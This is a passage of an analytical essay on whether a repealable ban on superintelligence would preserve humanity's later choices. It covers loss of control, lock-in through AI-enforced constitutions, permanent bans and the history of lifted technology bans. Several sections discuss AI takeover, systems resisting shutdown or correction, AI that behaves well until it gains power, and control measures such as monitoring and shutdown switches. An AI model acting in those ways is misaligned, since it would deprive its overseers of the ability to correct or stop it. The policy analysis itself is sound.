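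In that case people might keep many private choices, such as where to live and whom to marry, but they would lose the collective ones, including how to govern themselves, what to do with the planet's resources and whether to switch the AI off. They would probably also lose the choice to build a different superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI systems might kill humans to stop them from making powerful competitors.

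Not every loss of control is permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). An AI agent that engineers remove from a company's network within a day would score low on both. Only the most persistent events would support premise 1.

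Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction for slower changes. A government that lets AI run its ports and tax offices can take the work back as long as it keeps people who know how to do it and institutions able to order the change. The loss of human influence becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore it. That could happen gradually, as one office after another stops training people for jobs that AI does better.

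Christiano thinks humanity would probably lose control permanently if superintelligence were built with present methods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a statement in which he expected that humanity would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the two figures imply at least a 30% chance of takeover once somebody builds it. Both figures are loose guesses, so the 30% is less exact than it looks.

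Those who expect AI to resist people usually argue that more resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system might seek both without any hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen, but say it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention, because that depends on the system and the limits on it.

### Lock-in by whoever controls the AI

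Lock-in is a state of the world that persists for a very long time and resists change. If developers solve the control problem and superintelligence does exactly what its owners want, the owners will still be able to make later choices, but everyone else may lose that ability.

MacAskill sets out how this could work, relying on *AGI and Lock-in*, a longer study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The definition covers a world whose rulers could still change course but almost certainly won't.

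MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of what has kept societies changing. This is his answer to an objection he takes seriously, that no regime has lasted forever and none ever will.

| What has ended or changed regimes | What advanced AI could alter |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds do not age, and new medicine could greatly extend human life |
| The next generation has different values | Designers choose the values of AI systems, and parents might choose those of their children |
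| Officials reinterpret the founding rules | An AI enforces them as the founders meant them |
| Soldiers or citizens rebel | Robot police and soldiers obey the rules, and citizens may support the regime by design |
| Inventions, plagues and famines upset the order | AI foresees and manages them, and in time little remains to invent |
| Foreign rivals attack | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack |

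Enforcing the rules is the most technical part. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. It gives this AI authority over the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not. It stores copies of the AI in several places so no single attack can destroy them all.

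AI systems that keep learning on the job may slowly change their goals, just as judges' readings of a constitution change over generations. Officials can deal with this by reloading a saved copy of the original system and having it check the ones in service. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant in the Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

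A regime does not need all of this in place on the first day. MacAskill describes leaders who can count on ten years in power, use those years to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity".

A hypothetical example shows why the doubling matters. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Suppose instead that a regime's first term is ten years, each new term is twice as long as the last, and the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one. Ten terms add up to more than 10,000 years, and the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving them all.

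MacAskill expects events this century to settle a large part of how well things go in the long run. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes spread, will fall by about a third, and he thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it is not a probability of tyranny, because it also counts milder effects such as which country leads the world when advanced AI arrives. The other two-thirds of the variance would remain open.

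Whether a lock-in is irreversible depends on who is choosing. A world dictator could decide to give up power, and MacAskill grants that a dictatorship leaves many futures possible in principle. But he doubts that a dictator would use this freedom well, since people often improve their moral views by having to defend them, and nobody could make a dictator defend theirs. Everyone else could not reverse the lock-in.

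Lock-in is also a reason to doubt that alignment research alone will make superintelligence safe. A regime can use AI to make itself permanent only if the AI reliably follows its instructions. Better alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely but a permanent regime easier to build, unless people also settle who gives the instructions.

### Knowledge that nobody can recall

Building superintelligence would also take away everyone's option of living in a world where nobody knows how to build it. This loss would be much more certain than the others because it doesn't depend on the system behaving badly. Even if its makers switched off a perfectly obedient superintelligence after a week, its design would still exist.

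Secrecy might slow the spread of superintelligence, but Christiano told Patel that the leading AI companies are not secure enough to keep such a secret. If one of them produced very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A thief who copied the finished system could run it without repeating the training.

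Building superintelligence would almost certainly add to knowledge that already cannot be taken back, but this loss matters less than it might seem, because a developer also needs many specialised chips, which governments could still control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that the technical knowledge behind capable AI is already widespread, and that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. They conclude that limits on who may build advanced AI will become impractical as costs fall, which is an objection to a ban but not to premise 1.

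Building superintelligence would make a later ban harder to enforce. Suppose, for illustration, that the first superintelligence took 10<sup>28</sup> computing operations to train. If the requirement keeps falling threefold each year, developers could train an equally able system within the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations a little over eight years later. Governments that built superintelligence and then regretted it would have to police far smaller projects than governments that had banned it first. A ban that also restricted research could slow the fall in computing requirements, but it would have to come before the discoveries it was meant to prevent.

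### Would people have time to correct mistakes?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society about as much as the industrial revolution did, but gradually, with people finding and fixing faults along the way, rather than in a single irreversible step. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but think the danger comes from the power it is given. They expect people to hand over that power slowly, and only to systems that have proved reliable.

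"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that misunderstood instructions like this would fail on small errands long before anyone let it run something important. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep control. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

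Narayanan and Kapoor see many ways to keep control of an AI system that fall between approving its every action and trusting it completely. Operators can audit the system before and during use, monitor it for odd behaviour, give it access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically and design its actions so that people can undo them. They acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an important engineering problem, and note that better AI also improves the detection of deception and that the people checking a system can examine its internals.

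All this may well be right about the AI that most people will meet at work, but it applies less to superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt anyone will build. They think AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than humans working with AI, and they predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. A superintelligence would by definition far outdo trained people at both, and also at hiding its intentions. A reader can agree with most of their essay and still think that people could not correct a superintelligence if someone built one.

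The paperclip robot also fails where people can see it. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the small errands, and people would trust it because of that record. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes, among other claims, that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can manage the risk through control alone, without alignment.

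In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously without worrying much about it. Two months later, Axios described a year of great leaps in AI's ability to speed up AI research. Semafor reported that Christiano long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, but changed position after watching recent progress. This doesn't prove that a discontinuity will happen, but one now looks less remote than it did when the essay came out.

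Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0 or 1, and further measurements settled it. More observation would not settle the yearly risk of nuclear war in the same way. They treat the uncertainty about misalignment as a reason against drastic policies, but it is equally a reason to wait to build superintelligence until research shows whether the danger is real.

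### What if the system accepts correction?

Developers might succeed in building a superintelligence that lets people correct it and switch it off. If the results were bad, people could then shut it down and ban building another. They would be back where they started, except that knowledge would have spread.

A shutdown switch would keep the decision to build superintelligence reversible only if it stayed usable. If hospitals, power grids and food supplies came to depend on the system, shutting it down could kill millions of people, and building it would have been irreversible in practice. If one company or government controlled the switch, everyone else would depend on its willingness to use it, and the danger of lock-in would remain. The next developer might also build a system without a switch.

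It is not clear that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence that people could control. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of achieving this. He describes to Patel a hope that AI systems will work out the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving one another, which would leave people depending on systems they had not yet learned to control.

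### Could superintelligence widen later choices?

People who favour building can argue, against premise 1, that superintelligence could keep later choices open. If it went well, it could cure diseases, so that people now living would survive to make those choices. It could also warn of natural disasters and prevent them. MacAskill expects that advanced technology would let people predict and manage almost any environmental danger. Superintelligence might also let rival countries make treaties that neither side could break, and so avoid wars that would otherwise destroy many of the options later people would have had.

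How much superintelligence could protect later choices depends on background risk, the yearly chance of death or civilisational catastrophe from other causes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that ended humanity's ability to choose were 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. If building superintelligence had a 10% chance of ending that ability and would otherwise remove the background risk, then building now and waiting a hundred years would be about equally dangerous. Over a ten-year wait the background risk is only about 1%, so waiting looks far safer. The 0.1% is invented, and at a tenth of that figure the risk from waiting even a century would be only about 1%.

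The protection superintelligence might offer is a good reason to count the choices it could preserve as well as those it could destroy. It is a weaker reason to build soon, because waiting a decade or two would lose little of that protection unless the risk to civilisation from other causes is high. The benefit also depends on whose instructions the system follows. The foresight that would protect civilisation from floods and plagues would also protect a government from the shocks that have brought down others. Even a well-controlled superintelligence might therefore give its owners many more choices and everyone else fewer.

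### When the choice closes

The choice may close before anyone builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues worry that AI at roughly human level could automate AI research and set off rapid gains that nobody controls, so they want to stop development before that point. Christiano expects that developers who wanted to slow down once such a process had begun would lose a lot by doing so, partly because rivals could steal what they had made. The constitution-enforcing scheme needs only AI of about human level, and MacAskill thinks a group could probably reach lock-in escape velocity already. He suggests that the American founders may have done so by accident, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal principles into the institutions that follow.

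If the choice is closed off that early, a ban that began only at superintelligence would come too late to prevent some of the losses described here. It would not stop a government from using human-level AI to entrench itself, and enforcing the ban might even help a government do so. Premise 1 would then support an earlier and broader ban.

Deploying a superintelligence, rather than building it, could be the step that closes off later choices. Narayanan and Kapoor place the danger in deployment, when people connect AI to things that matter, and they expect this to take a long time. On that view, building a superintelligence in a sealed laboratory would only rule out a return to a world in which nobody knew how to build one. Governments could build it, study it and still decide against using it, which would be an alternative to a ban and would teach them more than waiting. Christiano disagrees,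 arguing that humans might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. They disagree about whether anyone could keep a superintelligence without giving it power, and nobody can safely test that on a real one.

### How large a chance premise 1 needs

Premise 1 requires only a substantial chance that building superintelligence would end humanity's ability to choose again, and what counts as substantial depends on how much would be lost by waiting. In the worked example, a 10% chance of catastrophe justified giving up about 2% of the value of success to wait. The acceptable loss shrinks steadily as the danger does, and there is no threshold at which the case for waiting suddenly fails.

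Counting lock-in as well as extinction and takeover raises the chance of a disastrous and final outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence escapes control and, if it does not, a 10% chance that its owners use it to establish a permanent tyranny about as bad as losing control. The chance of such an outcome is then 19%, and the largest acceptable loss from waiting rises from about 2% to nearly 5%. That increase is justified only if the extra time would also show people how to prevent the tyranny. Safety research alone would not be enough, because who controls the system is a political question.

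A ban is more likely to preserve later choices only if the chance that superintelligence would close them off is larger than the chance that they disappear during the ban. If that background risk were, for illustration, 0.1% a year, it would reach about 2% over a twenty-year ban. This is well below a 10% risk from superintelligence but above a 1% risk. The background risk accumulates each year, so the case for a ban on these grounds weakens the longer it lasts.

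## Whether a permanent ban would close off later choices

Premise 2 of the argument for a ban is that a ban leaves open the choice to build superintelligence. Critics doubt that governments would lift a ban, though few deny that they could. Some also think that the powers needed to enforce a long ban would do lasting damage.

### How a temporary ban could harden

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, describes three ways an indefinite ban could come about. Governments could write an open-ended prohibition into law because they fear AI in general, much as people now fear human cloning. They could impose a short ban and keep extending it, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became a plan to close every plant. Or regulators could leave AI development legal but regulate it so heavily that nobody does it. Barnett's example is American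 nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett put the chance between 10% and 50% that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. Advanced AI here means AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. A ban that governments lifted after fifteen years could count, so the estimate is not the chance of a permanent ban. Barnett separately discusses the possibility that humanity never builds such AI, and does not find it particularly plausible.

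In another respect, Barnett's estimate is too low for this purpose, because it covers every possible future, including those in which governments never restrict AI. If governments had an even chance of imposing some ban, for example, a 25% overall chance of an indefinite ban would mean that half of all bans became indefinite. So Barnett's range can't be used directly as the chance that a given ban will become indefinite.

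Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary ban by default, mainly because of the proof of safety they would ask for before lifting it. Many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded strict proof, he doubts that developers could supply it within decades, or perhaps centuries. People who want to protect jobs, or who simply dislike change, could also defend the ban for reasons unrelated to safety.

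A ban might also become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasted. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If that continued through a ten-year ban, a developer could buy between 10 and 32 times as much computing for the same money when the ban was lifted, and AI might improve suddenly. Governments that expected this would have a reason to keep the ban, and that reason would grow stronger each year.

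Good design could reduce this problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines states raising the limit on training in steps instead of ending the agreement all at once. Finke also examined eight arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. They mostly deal with withdrawal by a single state.

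Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all agree. But if the treaty has no provision for ending or withdrawal, a state usually has no right to withdraw on its own. A ban without such a provision could therefore outlast the danger because one government refused to end it.

Finke would reverse the default. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the states could not agree on those conditions in time, the agreement would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. This makes the ban much less likely to become permanent, but developers who expected it to expire could spend the five years preparing to race. The ban could also lapse because states failed to agree, even if superintelligence was still dangerous.

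The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, but his recent work gives reasons to fear a permanent ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns of a brief moratorium that "calcifies" into a permanent ban in practice, or that governments could extend indefinitely without ever declaring it permanent. He compares the people deciding to a swimmer who balks at cold water, thinking "not now" and then thinking the same thing a minute later.

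Postponement could go on indefinitely even if everyone acts rationally. The people with influence over the decision will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they have a personal reason to wait some decades for a safer system. By then, Bostrom suggests, other healthy people will have taken their place, with their own reasons to wait. The postponement should end if research keeps reducing the danger, because eventually even young and healthy people would rather go ahead. It could continue if the danger stopped falling at a level they were unwilling to accept.

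Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about postponement by a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. He compares three kinds of pause, and the risk that a pause becomes permanent rises as it covers more of the world.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Risk of permanence |
|---|---|---|
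| The leading developer slows down alone | A competitor catches up | Low |
| One government imposes a moratorium | That government changes its mind | Higher, especially if a popular movement has stigmatised the very idea of superintelligence |
| States agree on a worldwide prohibition and enforce it tightly | The states decide together to lift it | Highest, because development could not continue anywhere |

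The ban discussed here belongs in the bottom row. Its supporters want tight enforcement because, if developers could evade the ban, the least careful one would decide whether to build superintelligence. But evasion would also force governments to reconsider the ban, so preventing evasion raises the risk that the ban becomes permanent. To lower that risk, Bostrom suggests more limited deals, such as an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

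Most of the other risks of a pause that Bostrom lists have little to do with permanence. Developers might move underground or to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. Badly written rules might produce paperwork without improving safety. Signatories might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. A recession might make people more hostile to each other, and the campaign for a pause might radicalise some supporters or unite the AI companies against safety researchers. The world would also have to face its other dangers without more advanced AI to help. These are reasons to think a ban would be harmful or ineffective, so they count against premise 3.

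Some items on the list do concern later choices, but they describe ways a pause could prevent a later ban. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers might eventually be able to build superintelligence on consumer computers, and no government could then stop them.

Supporters of a ban reply that a realistic worldwide pause would have no set length and would end when the world agreed either that building superintelligence was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This answers the complaint that a short ban might turn into a long one, since nobody would have promised a short one. But the ban could still be permanent, because agreement might never come. Requiring less agreement would reduce the chance that the ban becomes permanent but raise the chance that governments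 lift it too soon.

### What a permanent ban would cost

Bostrom compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building raises life expectancy when

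(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom calculates that building superintelligence would increase people's average remaining years of life if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, people would live an average of 140 more years, compared with 40 if nobody builds it. He likens the decision to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

In the earlier worked example, superintelligence that goes well is worth 100 and a world that never builds it is worth 20. On the same scale, a world that never builds it is worth just under 3 in this model. The threshold depends mostly on how much longer people would live if superintelligence went well. Bostrom also considers a case in which success raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, and the threshold then falls to 33%. If ordinary medicine doubled the 40 years to 80 while success still brought 1,400, the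 threshold would fall only to about 94%.

The model also assumes that only people now alive count, that a year of life is worth the same however far away it is, and that no other technology will ever extend life as much. Bostrom states the first assumption explicitly and leaves future generations for later work. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Critics dispute these assumptions. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that the model leaves out what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that the ethical framework settles the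 answer in advance, because anyone who assumes that humanity should risk almost anything to make the present generation immortal, and that only AI can do it, will conclude that humanity should gamble on AI.

A defender of the paper replied in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thread that real governments use an even narrower basis, because voters care little about people in other countries, let alone people who don't yet exist. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that a decision that could end humanity should rest on the same basis.

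The 97% threshold applies only to a ban that nobody ever lifts. It is not a reason to build today rather than in twenty years, and when Bostrom treats the date as a choice, a short delay is often best. The threshold is an argument against a repealable ban only to the extent that opponents can show the ban would become permanent.

People who care about future generations may also fear that a permanent ban could keep humanity from ever reaching its potential. Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He counted permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as a form of existential catastrophe. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean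 extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form.

A permanent ban fits Bostrom's definition more easily than Ord's description of dystopia as a world with little or no value. A free and fairly prosperous world that lasted for thousands of years without superintelligence would not fit Ord's description. The ban would still cause a great loss if superintelligence were the only way to something much better, but a smaller one if people could extend their lives and reach other planets more slowly by other means.

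The two groups of critics also object to different bans. For a person aged 60 today, a century-long ban is as bad as a permanent one. For someone who counts all future people equally, a century's delay is a small loss, but a permanent ban may be an enormous one. As Barnett recounts, Bostrom calculated two decades earlier that a delay of more than 10 million years might be worthwhile if it cut the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Bostrom's arguments from that period support a very long ban but not a permanent one, whereas his 2026 model counts against both.

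Other possible losses depend on whether AI systems could have experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which reports expert forecasts about such systems, lists the "risk of permanence" as a consideration against a moratorium on creating them. If the existence of digital minds would be a great good, a temporary moratorium that became permanent would prevent it. Nobody knows whether it would be, and the possibility that people would create minds that suffer is a reason to wait.

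Even a short ban would cause deaths that lifting it later could not reverse. Bostrom puts the number of deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligence would not prevent all of them, and new treatments would take time to reach people. But if it would have prevented half, about 31 million more people would die in each extra year of a ban.

Scott Alexander thinks a world without AI would also be unstable, and in *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) he predicts that its future would be "short and grim". He thinks humanity would most likely wipe itself out with synthetic biology. Otherwise, he expects economic stagnation, more authoritarian government and falling birth rates to weaken civilisation. Without AI, he puts the chance that humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century at 50% or more, compared with about a 20%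 chance that AI destroys the world.

Astral Codex Ten's 50% figure combines two outcomes, one in which everyone is dead and one in which people live in a poor and badly governed world. Nobody could lift a ban in the first, but people in the second still could, and might be keener to do so. Alexander doesn't say how he divides the 50% between them, so readers can't tell from the figure how likely the choice is to disappear. He also doesn't conclude that developers should hurry. He thinks short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding too much to the risk of social collapse.

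### Would a long ban need a police state?

Barnett argues that a ban would need very intrusive enforcement to last more than a few decades. A country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to abolish tax havens, even though the rewards of being a tax haven are far smaller. The cost of breaking the ban would also fall. Barnett infers from one estimate of how much computing the human brain does that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The MIRI draft treaty prohibits training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

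An indefinite ban would have to limit progress in algorithms as well as hardware. Much of that progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean restricting what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Barnett concludes that "a global police state" is plausibly the only way to sustain such a ban, although he admits that this is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He does not accuse supporters of a ban of wanting a police state, and he agrees that one would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that such a catastrophe was coming.

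Some of the damage might outlast the ban. Barnett points out that East Germans are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. People who had lived under a surveillance regime might likewise remain distrustful after their government dismantled it. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Under such a tyranny, people would lose the choice to build superintelligence along with most of their other choices.

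MIRI's researchers accept that a halt could lock in a harmful regime or set of values. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team rates this risk for four strategies. It rates the risk as middling for a worldwide halt and for leaving AI companies mostly alone, and as high for an American government project to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues add that without a ban, between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. These researchers favour a halt, but they are right that the fair comparison is between the risk of tyranny under a ban and the risk of tyranny from building superintelligence.

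Scher and colleagues also agree with Barnett about where the trends lead. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Instead, they propose restricting research before it reaches that point. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they hope to check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would be intrusive for those specialists, but it would affect far fewer people than monitoring everyone.

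This would be harder to keep up over generations. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, a training run that cost $1 million today would cost about $250 in thirty years. Inspectors could then no longer rely on finding large data centres, and the ban would depend almost entirely on stopping people from discovering or sharing better methods. Scher and colleagues' answer to Barnett is therefore plausible for the first few decades but much weaker for the next century.

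Others think the police state would never come. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the worry about world dictatorship "silly" because states usually don't sign global treaties, or the treaties don't work. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expects them to stop once it interferes with their laptops. He doubts a total stop would last more than a few decades. When he sharply cut developers' computing power in an online forecasting tool, he could push its predicted date for the singularity back from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. A commenter on Barnett's essay likewise thought people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarianism.

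Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the twentieth century. His examples show that oppressive governments are common, but none has ever ruled the whole world. The commenters' reply also raises a problem for supporters of a ban. If people would abandon a ban before accepting what it takes to enforce it, the ban won't be permanent, but it might collapse when superintelligence has become cheap to build and is still dangerous.

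Another group of critics expects regulators to stifle one field while the rest of society carries on as before. Scott Alexander gives a fitting example in Astral Codex Ten. He suggests that a century ago, people would have said only a supremely competent police state could stop Californians from building houses, yet California has come close to doing so through ordinary regulation. If AI went the same way, Barnett would be wrong about the police state but right that a ban could last a long time. AI may be harder to regulate than housing, however, because neighbours can see a house going up, while a finished AI system is a file that people can copy.

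Governments may also have less reason to cheat than Barnett supposes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choices of rival powers and finds that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest when the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. The paper describes the room for such a moratorium as limited now but possibly growing. A ban based on shared fear would not need a world government to keep states in it, although each state would still have to police its own citizens. The ban would also tend to end when the fear did, so it would be less likely to become permanent.

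### Could any ban last forever?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they do not want it to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to the book, argues that the regime would eventually fail because researchers would find much more efficient methods or some rogue group would get around the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that holding humanity in its present state forever would take draconian control of people's thoughts and activities, and they would consider it a poor choice even without such control.

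Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has unlimited duration, even though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They would prefer to use the time gained to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology. Those people might be able to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt, which they think today's scientists could not do.

Under this plan, ending the ban on superintelligence depends on human genetic enhancement, which governments also restrict. Barnett lists the moratoriums on editing the human germline (genes that pass to later generations) among those that governments may never lift. Astral Codex Ten describes genetic enhancement as even easier to ban than AI. Governments cautious enough to ban superintelligence might well refuse to allow genetic enhancement too, and they would then need another way to decide when to lift the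 ban.

A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, because humanity can lift it only while people survive who are able to, and they could lose that ability in a catastrophe or under a regime they can't change. Suppose governments have a 1% chance of lifting the ban each year, and the background risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's ability to choose is 0.1% a year. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the ban is lifted is about 9%. If the background risk were 0.7% a year, roughly what Alexander's 50% a century would imply if every case permanently ended humanity's ability to choose, the chance would be about 41%. At the lower risk, a ban would very probably preserve the choice, but the higher risk would cast serious doubt on premise 2.

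A change in what people want is harder to classify. Barnett imagines a stable world government whose citizens, over centuries, come to see technological stagnation as natural and desirable. If they could lift the ban at any time and freely decided not to, the choice would still be open by the definition used here. If the government had controlled what they read and punished dissent, their contentment would be poor evidence that they still had a choice.

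A regime run by humans would find it very hard to maintain a ban forever, because its leaders die and their successors may think differently. For a ban to be permanent, the yearly chance of repeal would have to fall close to zero and stay there. The only known proposal for achieving that uses advanced AI to enforce the rules, as in MacAskill's example of a constitution guarded by loyal AI systems.

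That scheme needs only human-level AI, so a ban that covered only superintelligence would leave governments with the tools to make the ban permanent. The earlier halt that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce this danger, but the longer governments wait to impose it, the more capable the AI systems left in use will be. Drafters who want a ban to be repealable therefore have a reason to forbid the use of AI to police it without human control, and to write down the conditions for lifting it.

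## How often bans on technologies have been lifted

The law rarely stops a later government from ending a ban, so premise 2 depends on what governments choose to do. The only evidence comes from bans on other technologies. Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sorts these into moratoriums that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. A longer list of cases fits these two groups less neatly. For bans that still stand, the table counts years up to December 2026.

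| Ban | Start | End or current status | Years in force | Main reason it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (voluntary, worldwide) | July 1974 | Eased in February 1975 | Under 1 | Scientists agreed on containment rules |
| US funding of gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS | October 2014 | Ended in December 2017, but a new suspension began in May 2025 | 3 | Officials adopted a review procedure |
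| Nuclear power in Taiwan after 2025 | January 2017 | Law repealed in May 2019, but the last reactor closed in May 2025 | 2 | Voters wanted repeal, the government did not |
| New reactors in Belgium, with closure of the old ones | January 2003 | Repealed in May 2025 | 22 | War, energy prices and climate targets |
| Civil supersonic flight over the United States | 1973 | In force; regulators proposed repeal in June 2026 | 53 | Slow work on noise standards |
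| New reactors in Switzerland | January 2018 | In force; parliament voted for repeal in June 2026 | 8 | Voters may have the final say |
| Nuclear power in Denmark | 1985 | In force; under review since May 2025 | 41 | Little pressure for repeal until recently |
| Nuclear power in Germany | March 2011 | In force; the last reactors closed in April 2023 | 15 | Opposition older than the Fukushima accident |
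| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | October 1963 | In force | 63 | Underground tests stayed legal |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | In force, though some states have opted out | 40 | Repeal needs a three-quarters majority |
| Mining in Antarctica | January 1998 | In force | 28 | Any of 26 states can block repeal |
| Human reproductive cloning (Council of Europe treaty) | March 2001 | In force | 25 | Moral objections and little demand |
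| Heritable genome editing (Council of Europe treaty) | December 1999 | In force | 27 | Moral objections and safety fears |

None of these is a close match for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Most applied to one country or group of countries, and the 2014 pause stopped only public funding.

### Bans that ended quickly

Supporters of a repealable ban would most like to repeat the recombinant DNA moratorium. Biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that nearly all the work could go ahead if laboratories contained the organisms properly. The US National Institutes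 of Health issued matching guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen. The scientists who had imposed the moratorium could end it themselves, and they were eager to resume their research.

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing each project. In May 2025, after years of argument about whether such research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Barnett, writing before that order, counts the 2014 pause among the bans that ended quickly.

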